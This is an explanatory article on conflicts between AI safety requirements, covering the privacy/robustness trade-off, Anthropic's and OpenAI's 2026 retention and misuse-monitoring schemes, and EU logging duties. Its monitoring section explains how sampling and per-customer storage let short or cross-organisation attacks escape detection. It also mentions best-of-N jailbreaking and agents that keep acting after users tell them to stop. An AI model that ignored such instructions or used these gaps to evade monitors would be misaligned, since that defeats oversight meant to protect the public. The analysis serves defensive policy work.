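# Conflicts between AI safety requirements that cannot all be maximised

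## What it means for two safety requirements to conflict

Safety requirements for AI systems are conditions that a system or its operator has to meet. Laws, technical standards, contracts and company policies set these requirements, and one product often falls under several of these at once. Some of the requirements conflict. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge letters and logs every prompt and answer. When a letter turns out to be wrong, an investigator can use the log to work out what happened. But the log also contains patients' private details, which a thief could copy or a curious employee could read. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, give audit logs as an example of this tension between accountability and privacy.

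People who manage requirements usually group them under themes, such as logging, privacy or human oversight, so that they can compare what different sources demand. Requirements can conflict within a theme or across themes. The hospital's log, for example, supports traceability (the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did and why) but works against data minimisation (the principle of processing no more personal data than the purpose needs). A developer who has to defend the resulting system may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Where requirements conflict, the safety case has to justify what the developer gave up.

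### A definition

People use the word "conflict" for anything from an inconvenience to a contradiction, so it helps to fix a meaning. Let $D$ be the set of all available designs, where a design includes everything the developer and operator can choose: the model, its training, the log settings, the staff procedures. A requirement permits some of these designs and rules out the rest, so we can treat it as the subset of $D$ that it permits. Two requirements $R_1$ and $R_2$ conflict when each subset has members and no design lies in both:

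$$R_1 \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_2 \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_1 \cap R_2 = \varnothing.$$

If no design meets a requirement even on its own, that requirement is at fault and there is no conflict to resolve. With three or more requirements, the test is whether any design meets all of them, and checking them in pairs is not enough. For example, there might be three possible designs, A, B and C, where one requirement permits A and B, another permits B and C, and the third permits A and C. Some design then meets each pair of requirements, but no design meets all three.

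The formal idea is older than AI governance. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, studied the inconsistencies that arise when different stakeholders set goals for the same software. A survey from 2001, van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, restates the definition. Goals $G_1, \dots, G_n$ "diverge" if there is some circumstance $B$, called a boundary condition, for which the following hold:

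- $B$, the known facts about the setting, and all the goals together imply a contradiction.
- Dropping any one of the goals removes the contradiction.
- $B$ is not trivial: it is neither a contradiction itself nor a mere restatement that the goals fail.

Ordinary logical inconsistency is a special case of this.

*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) illustrates divergence with a mine pump controller. Its two goals are to have the pump on when the water is above a high threshold and off when a sensor detects methane. Both goals are reasonable, and a mine could run for years without trouble. But when high water and methane occur together, meeting both goals would require the controller to switch the pump on and off at the same moment.

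This fits the definition by sets, with control programs as the designs. A program meets a goal only if the goal holds whatever happens in the mine. A program that always runs the pump meets the water goal, and one that never runs it meets the methane goal. No program meets both, because water and gas can arrive together and no program can prevent that.

The engineers' version also specifies the circumstance in which the requirements conflict. Suppose the hospital must be able to reconstruct every faulty letter and must also delete its logs after 60 days. These rules conflict only when a fault is discovered after day 60, and the hospital can try to estimate how often that happens. *ACoRe* (2023), a paper on resolving goal conflicts automatically, describes the field's usual procedure as roughly finding the boundary conditions, ranking them by likelihood and severity, and then choosing countermeasures.

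### When the minimums are compatible and the maximums are not

Many requirements are matters of degree, such as how private or how robust a system is. These requirements can conflict in a weaker sense, where some design meets every minimum but no design does best on all of them. The trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, is the set of designs that cannot be improved on one requirement without getting worse on another. A design off the frontier is a poor choice because some other design is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one.

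In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, some in the ordinary way and some with differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training record can change the resulting model by much. The private method caps each record's influence on each training step (the "clipping bound"), then adds random noise in proportion to that cap. For the same amount of training, more noise means stronger privacy. The researchers then attacked each network with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the network misreads them. The table below shows the results for four networks with the same architecture, under an attack that uses only the network's answers.

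| Network | Noise level (higher is more private) | Attack success (lower is more robust) | On the frontier of these four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 27.5% | Yes |
| Private, clipping bound 1 | 2 | 36.3% | Yes |
| Private, clipping bound 1 | 3 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Private, clipping bound 10 | 3 | 91.5% | No |

Judged only on these two measures, the network in the last row is a worse choice than the one above it, which has the same noise level and is much harder to fool. Choosing among the other three means giving up some privacy or some robustness.

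Suppose a privacy rule requires a noise level of at least 2 and a security rule caps attack success at 50%. Two of the four networks satisfy both rules, so there is a trade-off but no conflict in the strict sense. If the security cap drops to 30%, only the ordinarily trained network meets it, and that network fails the privacy rule, so the two rules now conflict among these four designs. The threshold has changed but the frontier has not. A claim that "privacy conflicts with robustness" therefore means little unless it specifies how much of each the rules require.

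The table supports only tentative conclusions. Boenisch and colleagues attacked each network with 1,000 images, so part of the gap between 36.3% and 40.9% could be chance. The table also omits accuracy on ordinary images, and a design that another beats on two measures can still be on the frontier when a third is included.

### Four kinds of conflict and a test

Conflicts differ in what it would take to end them. Some can be proved mathematically, so better engineering cannot end them. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, mentions the well-known result that several common definitions of fairness between groups are mathematically impossible to satisfy together. Ending that conflict requires changing one of the definitions or finding a setting in which the assumptions of the proof do not hold.

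Other conflicts hold with present technology, meaning that nobody has a design that meets both requirements and nobody has shown that none exists. In 2021, privacy and robustness in training seemed to conflict in this way. Boenisch and colleagues found that most of their private networks were easier to fool, but they limited this conclusion to the current state of the art and pointed to theoretical work in which the two goals are equivalent in principle. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reported the opposite finding. Cresswell also describes a practical obstacle. The standard defence against adversarial examples trains on altered copies of each image, while private training has to process each record's contribution separately and account for every copy, so doing both takes far more time and memory.

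Conflicts between rules as written come from their wording. If one rule requires logs to be kept for at least 90 days and another for no more than 60, no system can comply with both. The purposes behind the rules may still be compatible. In the mine, the methane rule presumably exists because an electric motor can ignite the gas. A pump that cannot cause a spark would serve the purposes of both rules, but running it would still break the methane rule. Resolving such a conflict requires rewriting a rule, which the developer usually has no power to do.

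Finally, some conflicts are only apparent, and a better design removes them. Robustness falls by 64 percentage points between the first and last rows of the table, but most of that drop comes from a badly chosen clipping bound rather than from privacy itself. Lowering the bound from 10 to 1 at the same noise level recovers about four-fifths of the loss, so comparing only those two rows would greatly overstate the conflict between privacy and robustness.

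These labels can change. A conflict that holds with present technology becomes an apparent one if someone builds a design that meets both requirements, or a provable one if someone proves that no design can.

The test for any alleged conflict is whether anyone has shown a design that meets both requirements, and what it required. One working example proves that such a design exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none does, because the search may have been short or the searchers may have had little reason to succeed. Meeting both requirements can require more money or time, or a loss on another requirement that nobody was measuring.

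"Shown" has to mean properly tested, as the same research on privacy demonstrates. Before Boenisch and colleagues, Tursynbek and colleagues had reported that certain private settings also made a network more robust, which would have meant that one design could serve both aims. Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the observation on a similar network. An attack that follows the network's gradients (the numbers that indicate which changes to the image would most mislead it) stalled short of full success. But an attack that uses only the network's answers succeeded 98.3% of the time at one of the apparently robust settings, against 19.1% for ordinary training. Private training had pushed many gradients to zero and made others very large, an effect called gradient masking, so the first attack had little to follow even though the network was easy to fool.

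### Two catalogues of tensions

Researchers have recognised for some years that the aims of AI ethics and safety can interfere with each other. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) collected ten interactions among six properties: accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. They worried that developers resolve tensions haphazardly, by letting one principle override the others. Nine of the interactions are between pairs of properties. The tenth is between transparency and both privacy and robustness, since published details of a model and its training data can help people re-identify individuals or design attacks. They suggest partial disclosure to trusted parties, with more detail for those who have earned more trust. This removes some of the conflict, but the public then has to rely on those parties.

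Several entries in the catalogue by Sanderson and colleagues are not conflicts, although it is often cited as a list of them. Transparency tends to help fairness because it exposes unfair systems. Defences against adversarial examples can raise accuracy when the training set is small, but tend to lower it when the set is large. Sanderson and colleagues also treat privacy and robustness as broadly compatible, citing methods that build in both, whereas Boenisch and colleagues measured a trade-off. These findings can both be right because they describe different designs, and how two aims relate depends on the designs that people try.

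Cresswell's survey is more systematic and more pessimistic. It covers five aims: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (having a system indicate how sure it is). For each of the ten pairs, Cresswell looked for ways in which a standard technique for one aim harms the other, and found at least one. Nearly all pairs showed harm in both directions, though the examples for fairness and explainability run only one way.

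For example, the clipping that makes training private protects everyone's privacy but makes the system less fair. A network learns most from the records it gets most wrong, because these produce the largest corrections, and they often include records from an under-represented group. Clipping cuts large corrections down to the cap and leaves small ones alone, so that group loses the most influence on training and accuracy falls further for it than for others.

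Explaining a model's predictions can also conflict with protecting privacy. A popular method, LIME, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one near that input. The simple model differs depending on whether the input was in the training data. An attacker can use this difference to guess whether a particular person's record was included, which is called membership inference. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, learning that someone's record was included effectively reveals their diagnosis.

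Cresswell's survey misreports a result from Boenisch and colleagues. Cresswell writes that private training raised the success rate of membership inference, the attack it is meant to resist, from 19% to 95%. The original figures, 19.1% and 95.3%, are success rates for adversarial examples. The 95.3% is also unrepresentative, because Boenisch and colleagues chose that network's settings to provoke gradient masking. Against private networks of the same architecture with a clipping bound of 1, adversarial examples succeeded between 21.6% and 26.0% of the time. Private training therefore did make these networks easier to fool, but only slightly when the settings were sensible.

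I read the survey as good evidence that side effects are common, but weak evidence about how many genuine conflicts there are. Cresswell deliberately looked for harm and set aside cases where two aims help each other. And when a technique serves one aim but damages another, a different design might still meet both requirements. Cresswell seems aware of this, and asks theorists for impossibility results that would identify which aims are truly irreconcilable, and experimenters for benchmarks that map the frontier across many aims at once.

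### What official guidance tells developers to do

The main American guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST says that trade-offs are usual and that treating each desirable characteristic separately will not make a system trustworthy. In NIST's view, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but it cannot determine the choice, which depends on the values at stake in the context. Developers should make that choice openly and be able to justify it.

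NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Together with the advice to balance characteristics, this suggests setting a minimum for each one and making trade-offs only above those minimums. NIST leaves the thresholds to human judgment, and its *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023) listed guidance on navigating trade-offs as work still to do. The framework is now under revision because a White House plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. When no design meets every requirement, developers can always choose not to deploy the system, an option they easily forget. The accompanying playbook, NIST's *Manage*, recommends weighing a system's risks against its benefits and asking whether AI is the right solution at all.

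In Europe the corresponding text is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a non-binding document written by a group of appointed experts. The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the final version discusses how to reconcile competing requirements more fully than the draft. The guidelines place trade-offs under the heading of accountability and ask developers to approach them through reasoned, evidence-based reflection. They also hold that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other requirements. In the terms used above, such a right is a floor that must be met whatever the gains elsewhere. Gasparotti and Hoffmann, in *Ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI"*, call the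 guidelines a useful first step but want concrete examples added to make them easier to apply.

The NIST framework and the European guidelines mostly address how to justify a trade-off. Prégent and Grinbaum's training course for engineers and reviewers, which builds on the checklist that followed the European guidelines, adds an earlier step. When a measure for one requirement undermines another, trainees first look for alternatives, especially measures that serve several requirements at once. They then rank what remains in tension and defend the ranking. In the course's 90-minute practical exercise, trainees discuss tensions last, if there is time.

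## Keeping prompts to detect misuse: Anthropic's 30-day rule and OpenAI's zero retention

Many businesses use AI models through an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive outputs. Some, often banks, hospitals and law firms, have arranged zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request. In 2026 this privacy requirement conflicted with a security requirement that providers detect people who use their models to prepare cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, prioritised detection, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised to keep zero retention. By late November both companies were offering much the same compromise, in which the customer stores the prompts and automated monitors search them.

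### Anthropic's rule of June 2026

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required users of its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, under the terms in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule applied first to Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic extended it to the 5.1 versions in August and the 5.2 versions in November, according to *Covered Models*. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. A business with zero retention had to switch retention on in at least one workspace to use Fable 5, but could keep zero retention in its other workspaces and on older models.

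By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer. It may keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

Anthropic had been considering such a change for some time. By 2 April it had finished an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to the update log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public framework for managing severe risks.

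Anthropic says it keeps prompts because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its examples include state espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the problem of stolen credentials. A thief using a customer's login looks like the customer until someone notices abnormal traffic.

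In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would displease customers used to zero retention and endanger the company's commercial success, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. Companies seldom invent safety reasons for policies that drive away paying customers, so this is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere, though not that Anthropic itself had to hold the data.

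### Why a pattern needs a memory

According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of the problem. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then later, in another, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a system administrator might ask any one of these questions, but together they may indicate an attack.

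A request to these APIs normally includes the whole conversation, so a check on a single request can detect a plan that develops over several messages. It can miss a plan that the user spreads across separate conversations or accounts.

A little notation shows why better classifiers cannot fix this. Let $x_t$ be the request that an account sends at time $t$. A per-request check computes a verdict $f(x_t)$ from that request alone. Suppose that request $b$ is innocent in most accounts but completes an attack in accounts that sent request $a$ the week before. The check returns the same verdict $f(b)$ in both cases, so it has to flag everyone who sends $b$ or no one. To separate the two groups, the system needs a memory $m_t$ that it updates with each request,

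$$m_t = g(m_{t-1}, x_t),$$

and this memory has to differ according to whether $a$ came before. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026): a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time.

If zero retention meant that nobody kept any information about past requests, it would provably conflict with detecting patterns across conversations. But the record can be very small. In the example, it is enough to store one bit per account, indicating whether the account has ever sent $a$. The practical dispute is about how much information to keep, in what form and where.

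Anthropic's older zero-retention arrangement already had a memory of this kind, because Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for these customers so that it can enforce its usage policy. This weakens one of Anthropic's own examples, the best-of-N attack. If a classifier flags most of the variations in such an attack, counting flags per account would reveal it without any stored prompts. Stored prompts matter more for attacks like the one Houze described, where no single request triggers a flag.

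Full prompts have two other advantages over labels. The first is that analysts who learn of a new kind of attack in October can search September's prompts for it, but probably not September's labels, because whoever designed the labels had to decide in advance what was worth noting. The second is that a person who has the prompts can check whether an alert is correct. Alerts still need checking even if they require two suspicious questions instead of one. If 1% of honest accounts ask each question in a given month, and the questions were independent, only 1 in 10,000 honest accounts would ask both, so an alert on the pair would raise a hundredth as many false alarms as an alert on one question. The real reduction is smaller because a company's own security staff are likely to ask both, and someone still has to sort them from the attackers.

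Some evidence suggests that real attacks span sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites Anthropic's September threat report, which describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This case supports Anthropic's description of the threat but does not establish how much stored content a monitor needs to catch such an attack.

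### OpenAI's promise and Anthropic's revision

On 19 August OpenAI announced that approved API customers would keep zero retention on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the most serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, including risks from AI agents that, for instance, keep acting after their users tell them to stop. But it objected that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, which conflicts with many organisations' security obligations. It did not name Anthropic. OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across interactions without letting its staff read the content.

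Bloomberg reported a day later that Anthropic would soften its own rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article on a site run by the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the stored data in their own cloud accounts. It had developed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Anthropic could hardly have consulted that many customers in the 13 days after OpenAI's post, so it was probably already working on the change.

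OpenAI began its rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the technology consultancy Convective. Anthropic's scheme had reached public beta by 24 November, the date of *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention. This is in tension with the August risk report, which called retention essential. Anthropic limits the exemption mainly to customers' own internal applications, still screens each request as it arrives, and can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. Anthropic seems to have judged that a known bank or manufacturer could go without cross-request monitoring for a few months, which suggests that the need for retention depends a good deal on the customer.

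Customers had several objections to the June rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that privacy rules had prevented financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models. According to Anthropic, a company that lets a new supplier store its data has to notify all of its customers and amend contracts. Anthropic also said that many companies work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and that these rules don't allow access by Anthropic's reviewers.

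At least one objector was not a regulated business. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. The foundation did not want to expose the questions to a company whose models it was testing.

Both providers had financial reasons for wanting a scheme they could describe as zero retention. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock market listing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. OpenAI stood to gain from any customer that the June rule had put off. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal read OpenAI's announcement as a bid for those customers.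 These interests are a reason to examine what the schemes do rather than rely on the zero-retention label.

### How the designs work

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the model answers requests from the customer's software as before, and Anthropic's existing classifiers still screen each request individually. The system then transfers the prompt and output to the customer's cloud storage, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer can encrypt this data with its own keys and decide who has access. An automated monitor scans a rolling window of the stored traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.

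When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it produces an alert file with no prompts or outputs in it. Anthropic calls these files "Safety Cases", though they are unrelated to the structured arguments that engineers call by that name. The customer's security team collects the file, looks up the relevant conversations in its own storage and decides what happened.

Who runs the monitor depends on where the customer buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google's service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Elsewhere, Anthropic operates them. According to Pogorelec, staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations in either case.

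OpenAI's system stores less. Convective describes how it works, drawing on OpenAI's implementation guide. When a classifier refers an exchange for further analysis or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where they expire after 30 days. The customer is not allowed to set its storage to delete them earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot open a record with its key alone.

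Automated software then examines related records together. If it identifies a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert, and uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates. The customer can share the relevant content with OpenAI to appeal or to help with an investigation.

The sampling matters for detection. In Houze's example no single question looks suspicious, so the classifier may refer none of them, and the monitor then depends on the sample. It needs at least two of an attacker's requests to see a connection. If the system samples a fraction $p$ of requests at random, the chance that it catches two or more out of $n$ is

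$$1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With a hypothetical sampling rate of 5%, this probability is about 26% for an attack of 20 requests and more than 99.9% for one of 200. Short attacks would therefore often escape detection, unlike long ones. OpenAI could raise these probabilities by having the classifier refer even faintly suspicious exchanges, but it would then have to store more of them.

OpenAI has issued the technical white paper it promised for September, and in its API documentation it refers customers to an appendix for details of an arrangement called Private Retention. Under it, OpenAI can tell a particular customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for zero retention. OpenAI then stores that customer's content on its own infrastructure, in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. This appears to be the second storage option that OpenAI previewed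 in August, in which the customer controls the keys.

The documentation also describes Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose on specific customers when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. This exception to zero retention resembles Anthropic's June rule, but it applies only to the customers OpenAI selects, while Anthropic's rule applies to everyone who uses a given model.

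| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The customer | The customer | OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys? | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, in the August preview |
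| What does the monitor read? | 30 days of prompts and outputs | A rolling window of traffic | Flagged and sampled exchanges | Flagged and sampled exchanges |
| What happens after an alert? | Approved Anthropic reviewers can read the flagged content | The customer gets an alert file without prompts or outputs | OpenAI gets a category and severity; the customer gets the full alert | OpenAI gets a category and severity; the customer gets the full alert |
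| Who investigates? | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, which may share content with OpenAI | The customer, which may share content with OpenAI |

### What customers took on

The customer-storage designs allow both zero retention and misuse detection if zero retention means that the provider keeps no content, but not if it means that the content no longer exists anywhere. Convective points out that a customer using OpenAI's scheme now holds up to 30 days of encrypted conversations, which few compliance teams would expect from something called zero retention. Anthropic likewise explains in its documentation that "not stored" under its new scheme means not stored by Anthropic.

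This is still a large improvement for a bank, which already holds sensitive records under its own controls and no longer has to trust another company with a copy. But the bank's cloud account now holds a month of prompts, which a thief who breaks in or an employee with the wrong permissions could find. It is also unsettled whether a court could order the disclosure of such logs in a lawsuit against the AI company, a problem related to the legal duties to keep and delete logs.

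Customers also now have to provide the staff who read the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes. Gogia made a similar remark in CBINEWS about OpenAI's design, that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation without removing it. Anthropic does not charge for its scheme, but the customer's cloud company bills for storing the data, reading and writing it, and moving it out of the cloud. The staff will probably cost more than the storage, because prompts are mostly text.

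Large banks have security teams that can handle this work, and Anthropic designed its scheme with such companies. A small clinic or law firm with the same duties of confidentiality may have nobody who can interpret an alert.

Customers also lose some features under Anthropic's scheme. Anthropic says they cannot submit new batches of requests or use its hosted service for running agents. On the models that the retention rule covers, customers that use their own encryption key also lose structured outputs, which make answers follow a fixed format. A business that needs one of these features can still choose ordinary 30-day retention for the workspace that uses it.

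### What providers can no longer investigate

Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer who received an alert could read the conversations and work out what the user was doing. With customer storage, the reviewer has nothing to read. In August, Gogia said the two companies differed over who should keep the evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep only the alert. Anthropic's new scheme moves it most of the way to OpenAI's position.

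How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. If a criminal has stolen a customer's login, the customer is the victim and wants to stop the misuse. It knows which of its employees should be using the model and for what, so it may well investigate better than Anthropic could. Alerting the customer is much less useful if the customer is the attacker, or if the person misusing the model works on the team that receives the alerts.

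OpenAI has kept more ways to deal with a dishonest customer than Anthropic has. It sees the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the account without reading anything. It can also impose Safety Retention, although it has promised to notify the customer in advance, which would warn a dishonest one. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts that go directly to customers and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. Anthropic still has the results of its per-request classifiers and can refuse to admit customers it does not trust. But it is less able to deal with a patient attacker inside an approved organisation than it was in June.

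Separate storage may also hide patterns that cross organisations. Suppose an attacker has stolen credentials from five companies and uses each for a fifth of the work. A provider that holds all the logs can compare them. If each company's records sit in its own account under its own keys, a monitor that reads one account at a time covers only a fifth of the attack. In its announcement, Anthropic writes of correlating data "across time and accounts" but does not say whether this includes accounts that belong to different customers.

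Both providers keep exceptions that let them hold some content themselves. Even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI retains any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it, because US law requires providers to report apparent cases. The classifier can detect such an image without a record of earlier requests, but a useful report needs more evidence than a category and a severity score.

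Anthropic's exception is broader and less clear. In its documentation, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, whatever arrangement the customer has. Read literally, this includes customers of the new scheme, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance that it keeps no copy of their data. A customer with strict confidentiality duties would want its contract to settle whether the exception applies.

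### Monitors that outsiders cannot inspect

The customer-storage designs require customers to trust a piece of software instead of the provider's staff. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes the promise that employees cannot see the data from the stronger promise that the provider's systems cannot. Wherever the prompts are stored, a program has to decrypt and read them to search for patterns. A customer therefore needs to know that the program sends out only alerts, and that nobody can secretly change it to send out more. At the time of that article, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its monitor uses to judge a pattern unsafe.

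Technology can supply part of the missing assurance. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that safety and privacy need not trade off against each other in the way people often assume. The proposed tools include confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot look into, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check cryptographically which program is running there. With both, a bank could confirm that the monitor reading its prompts is the version its auditors examined.

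Attestation identifies a program but does not show whether it works. Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so customers cannot compare a monitor that reads a full window of traffic with one that reads a sample, or compare either with the earlier per-request checks. Some privately trained networks seemed robust until researchers tried a different attack, and these monitors have not yet faced a comparable public test. So far, there is good evidence that the providers can run a monitor without holding the prompts, but very little evidence of how much misuse such a monitor catches.

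Tetali also lists open problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because attackers change their methods, so a provider has to revise its monitor often, and the bank's auditors have not examined each new version. The bank can insist on approving every version first, which means the monitor will lag behind the attackers, or it can let the provider update at will and go back to trusting the provider.

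## Duties to keep logs and duties to delete them: EU law and the ChatGPT preservation order

Anthropic and OpenAI could change their retention policies when customers objected. A company has less freedom when a law or court order sets how long it must keep its logs, and another law may require it to delete them. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk AI systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data they may keep and for how long. In the United States, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, even where privacy law might have required it to delete them.

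### What the two EU laws require

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its logging rules only to high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The GDPR binds the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

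| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | The same, for the logs the deployer controls |
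| GDPR, Article 5(1)(c), data minimisation | Controller | Process only the personal data that the purpose needs |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e), storage limitation | Controller | Keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purpose needs |
| GDPR, Article 17, right to erasure | Controller | Erase a person's data on request in certain cases, such as when the purpose no longer needs it |

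The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The GDPR allows personal data to be kept only as long as necessary, but it gives no fixed maximum because what is necessary depends on the purpose.

Article 12 leaves the content of the logs fairly open. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the system has to record events that help people identify risks, monitor the product after its sale and monitor its operation. A company can often do this with little personal data. For example, an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants could log the application number, the model version, the score and whether the recruiter followed the ranking, and leave the CV in its personnel files. An investigator with access to both could work out what happened. But if the employer deletes rejected applicants' CVs after three months, the log in month five shows that someone scored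 badly and no longer helps much to explain why. The employer would lose most of the traceability even if it kept the log for as long as the AI Act requires.

Some compliance guides make the conflict look worse than it is. *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)*, a practitioner's guide, lists the reference database and the identity of the people who review the results among the mandatory logs for high-risk AI. Bauer Group's draft *Record-Keeping* does much the same and adds the input data that led to a search. These items come from Article 12(3). *Article 12* limits that paragraph to remote biometric identification systems (Annex III, point 1(a)), such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12* states this limit correctly. An employer that followed the mistaken guides would record personal data that the AI Act does not require,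 and would struggle to justify it under the GDPR.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for providers and deployers as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The GDPR already applies to any logs companies keep.

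### Which law gives way

The AI Act's drafters foresaw this conflict and made an exception to the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, the minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, particularly EU data protection law. Article 26(6) makes the same exception for deployers. Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19* gives the period as six months, or longer where other law requires it, but omits that other law can also shorten it.

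Giving data protection law priority does not remove the conflict, because the GDPR defers to other laws too. Its right to erasure, in Article 17, does not apply to data that a company must process to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the employer in month two to erase the log entry. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires the employer to keep the entry unless data protection law provides otherwise. Whether data protection law does so depends on Article 17, which in turn depends on whether another law requires the employer to keep the entry.

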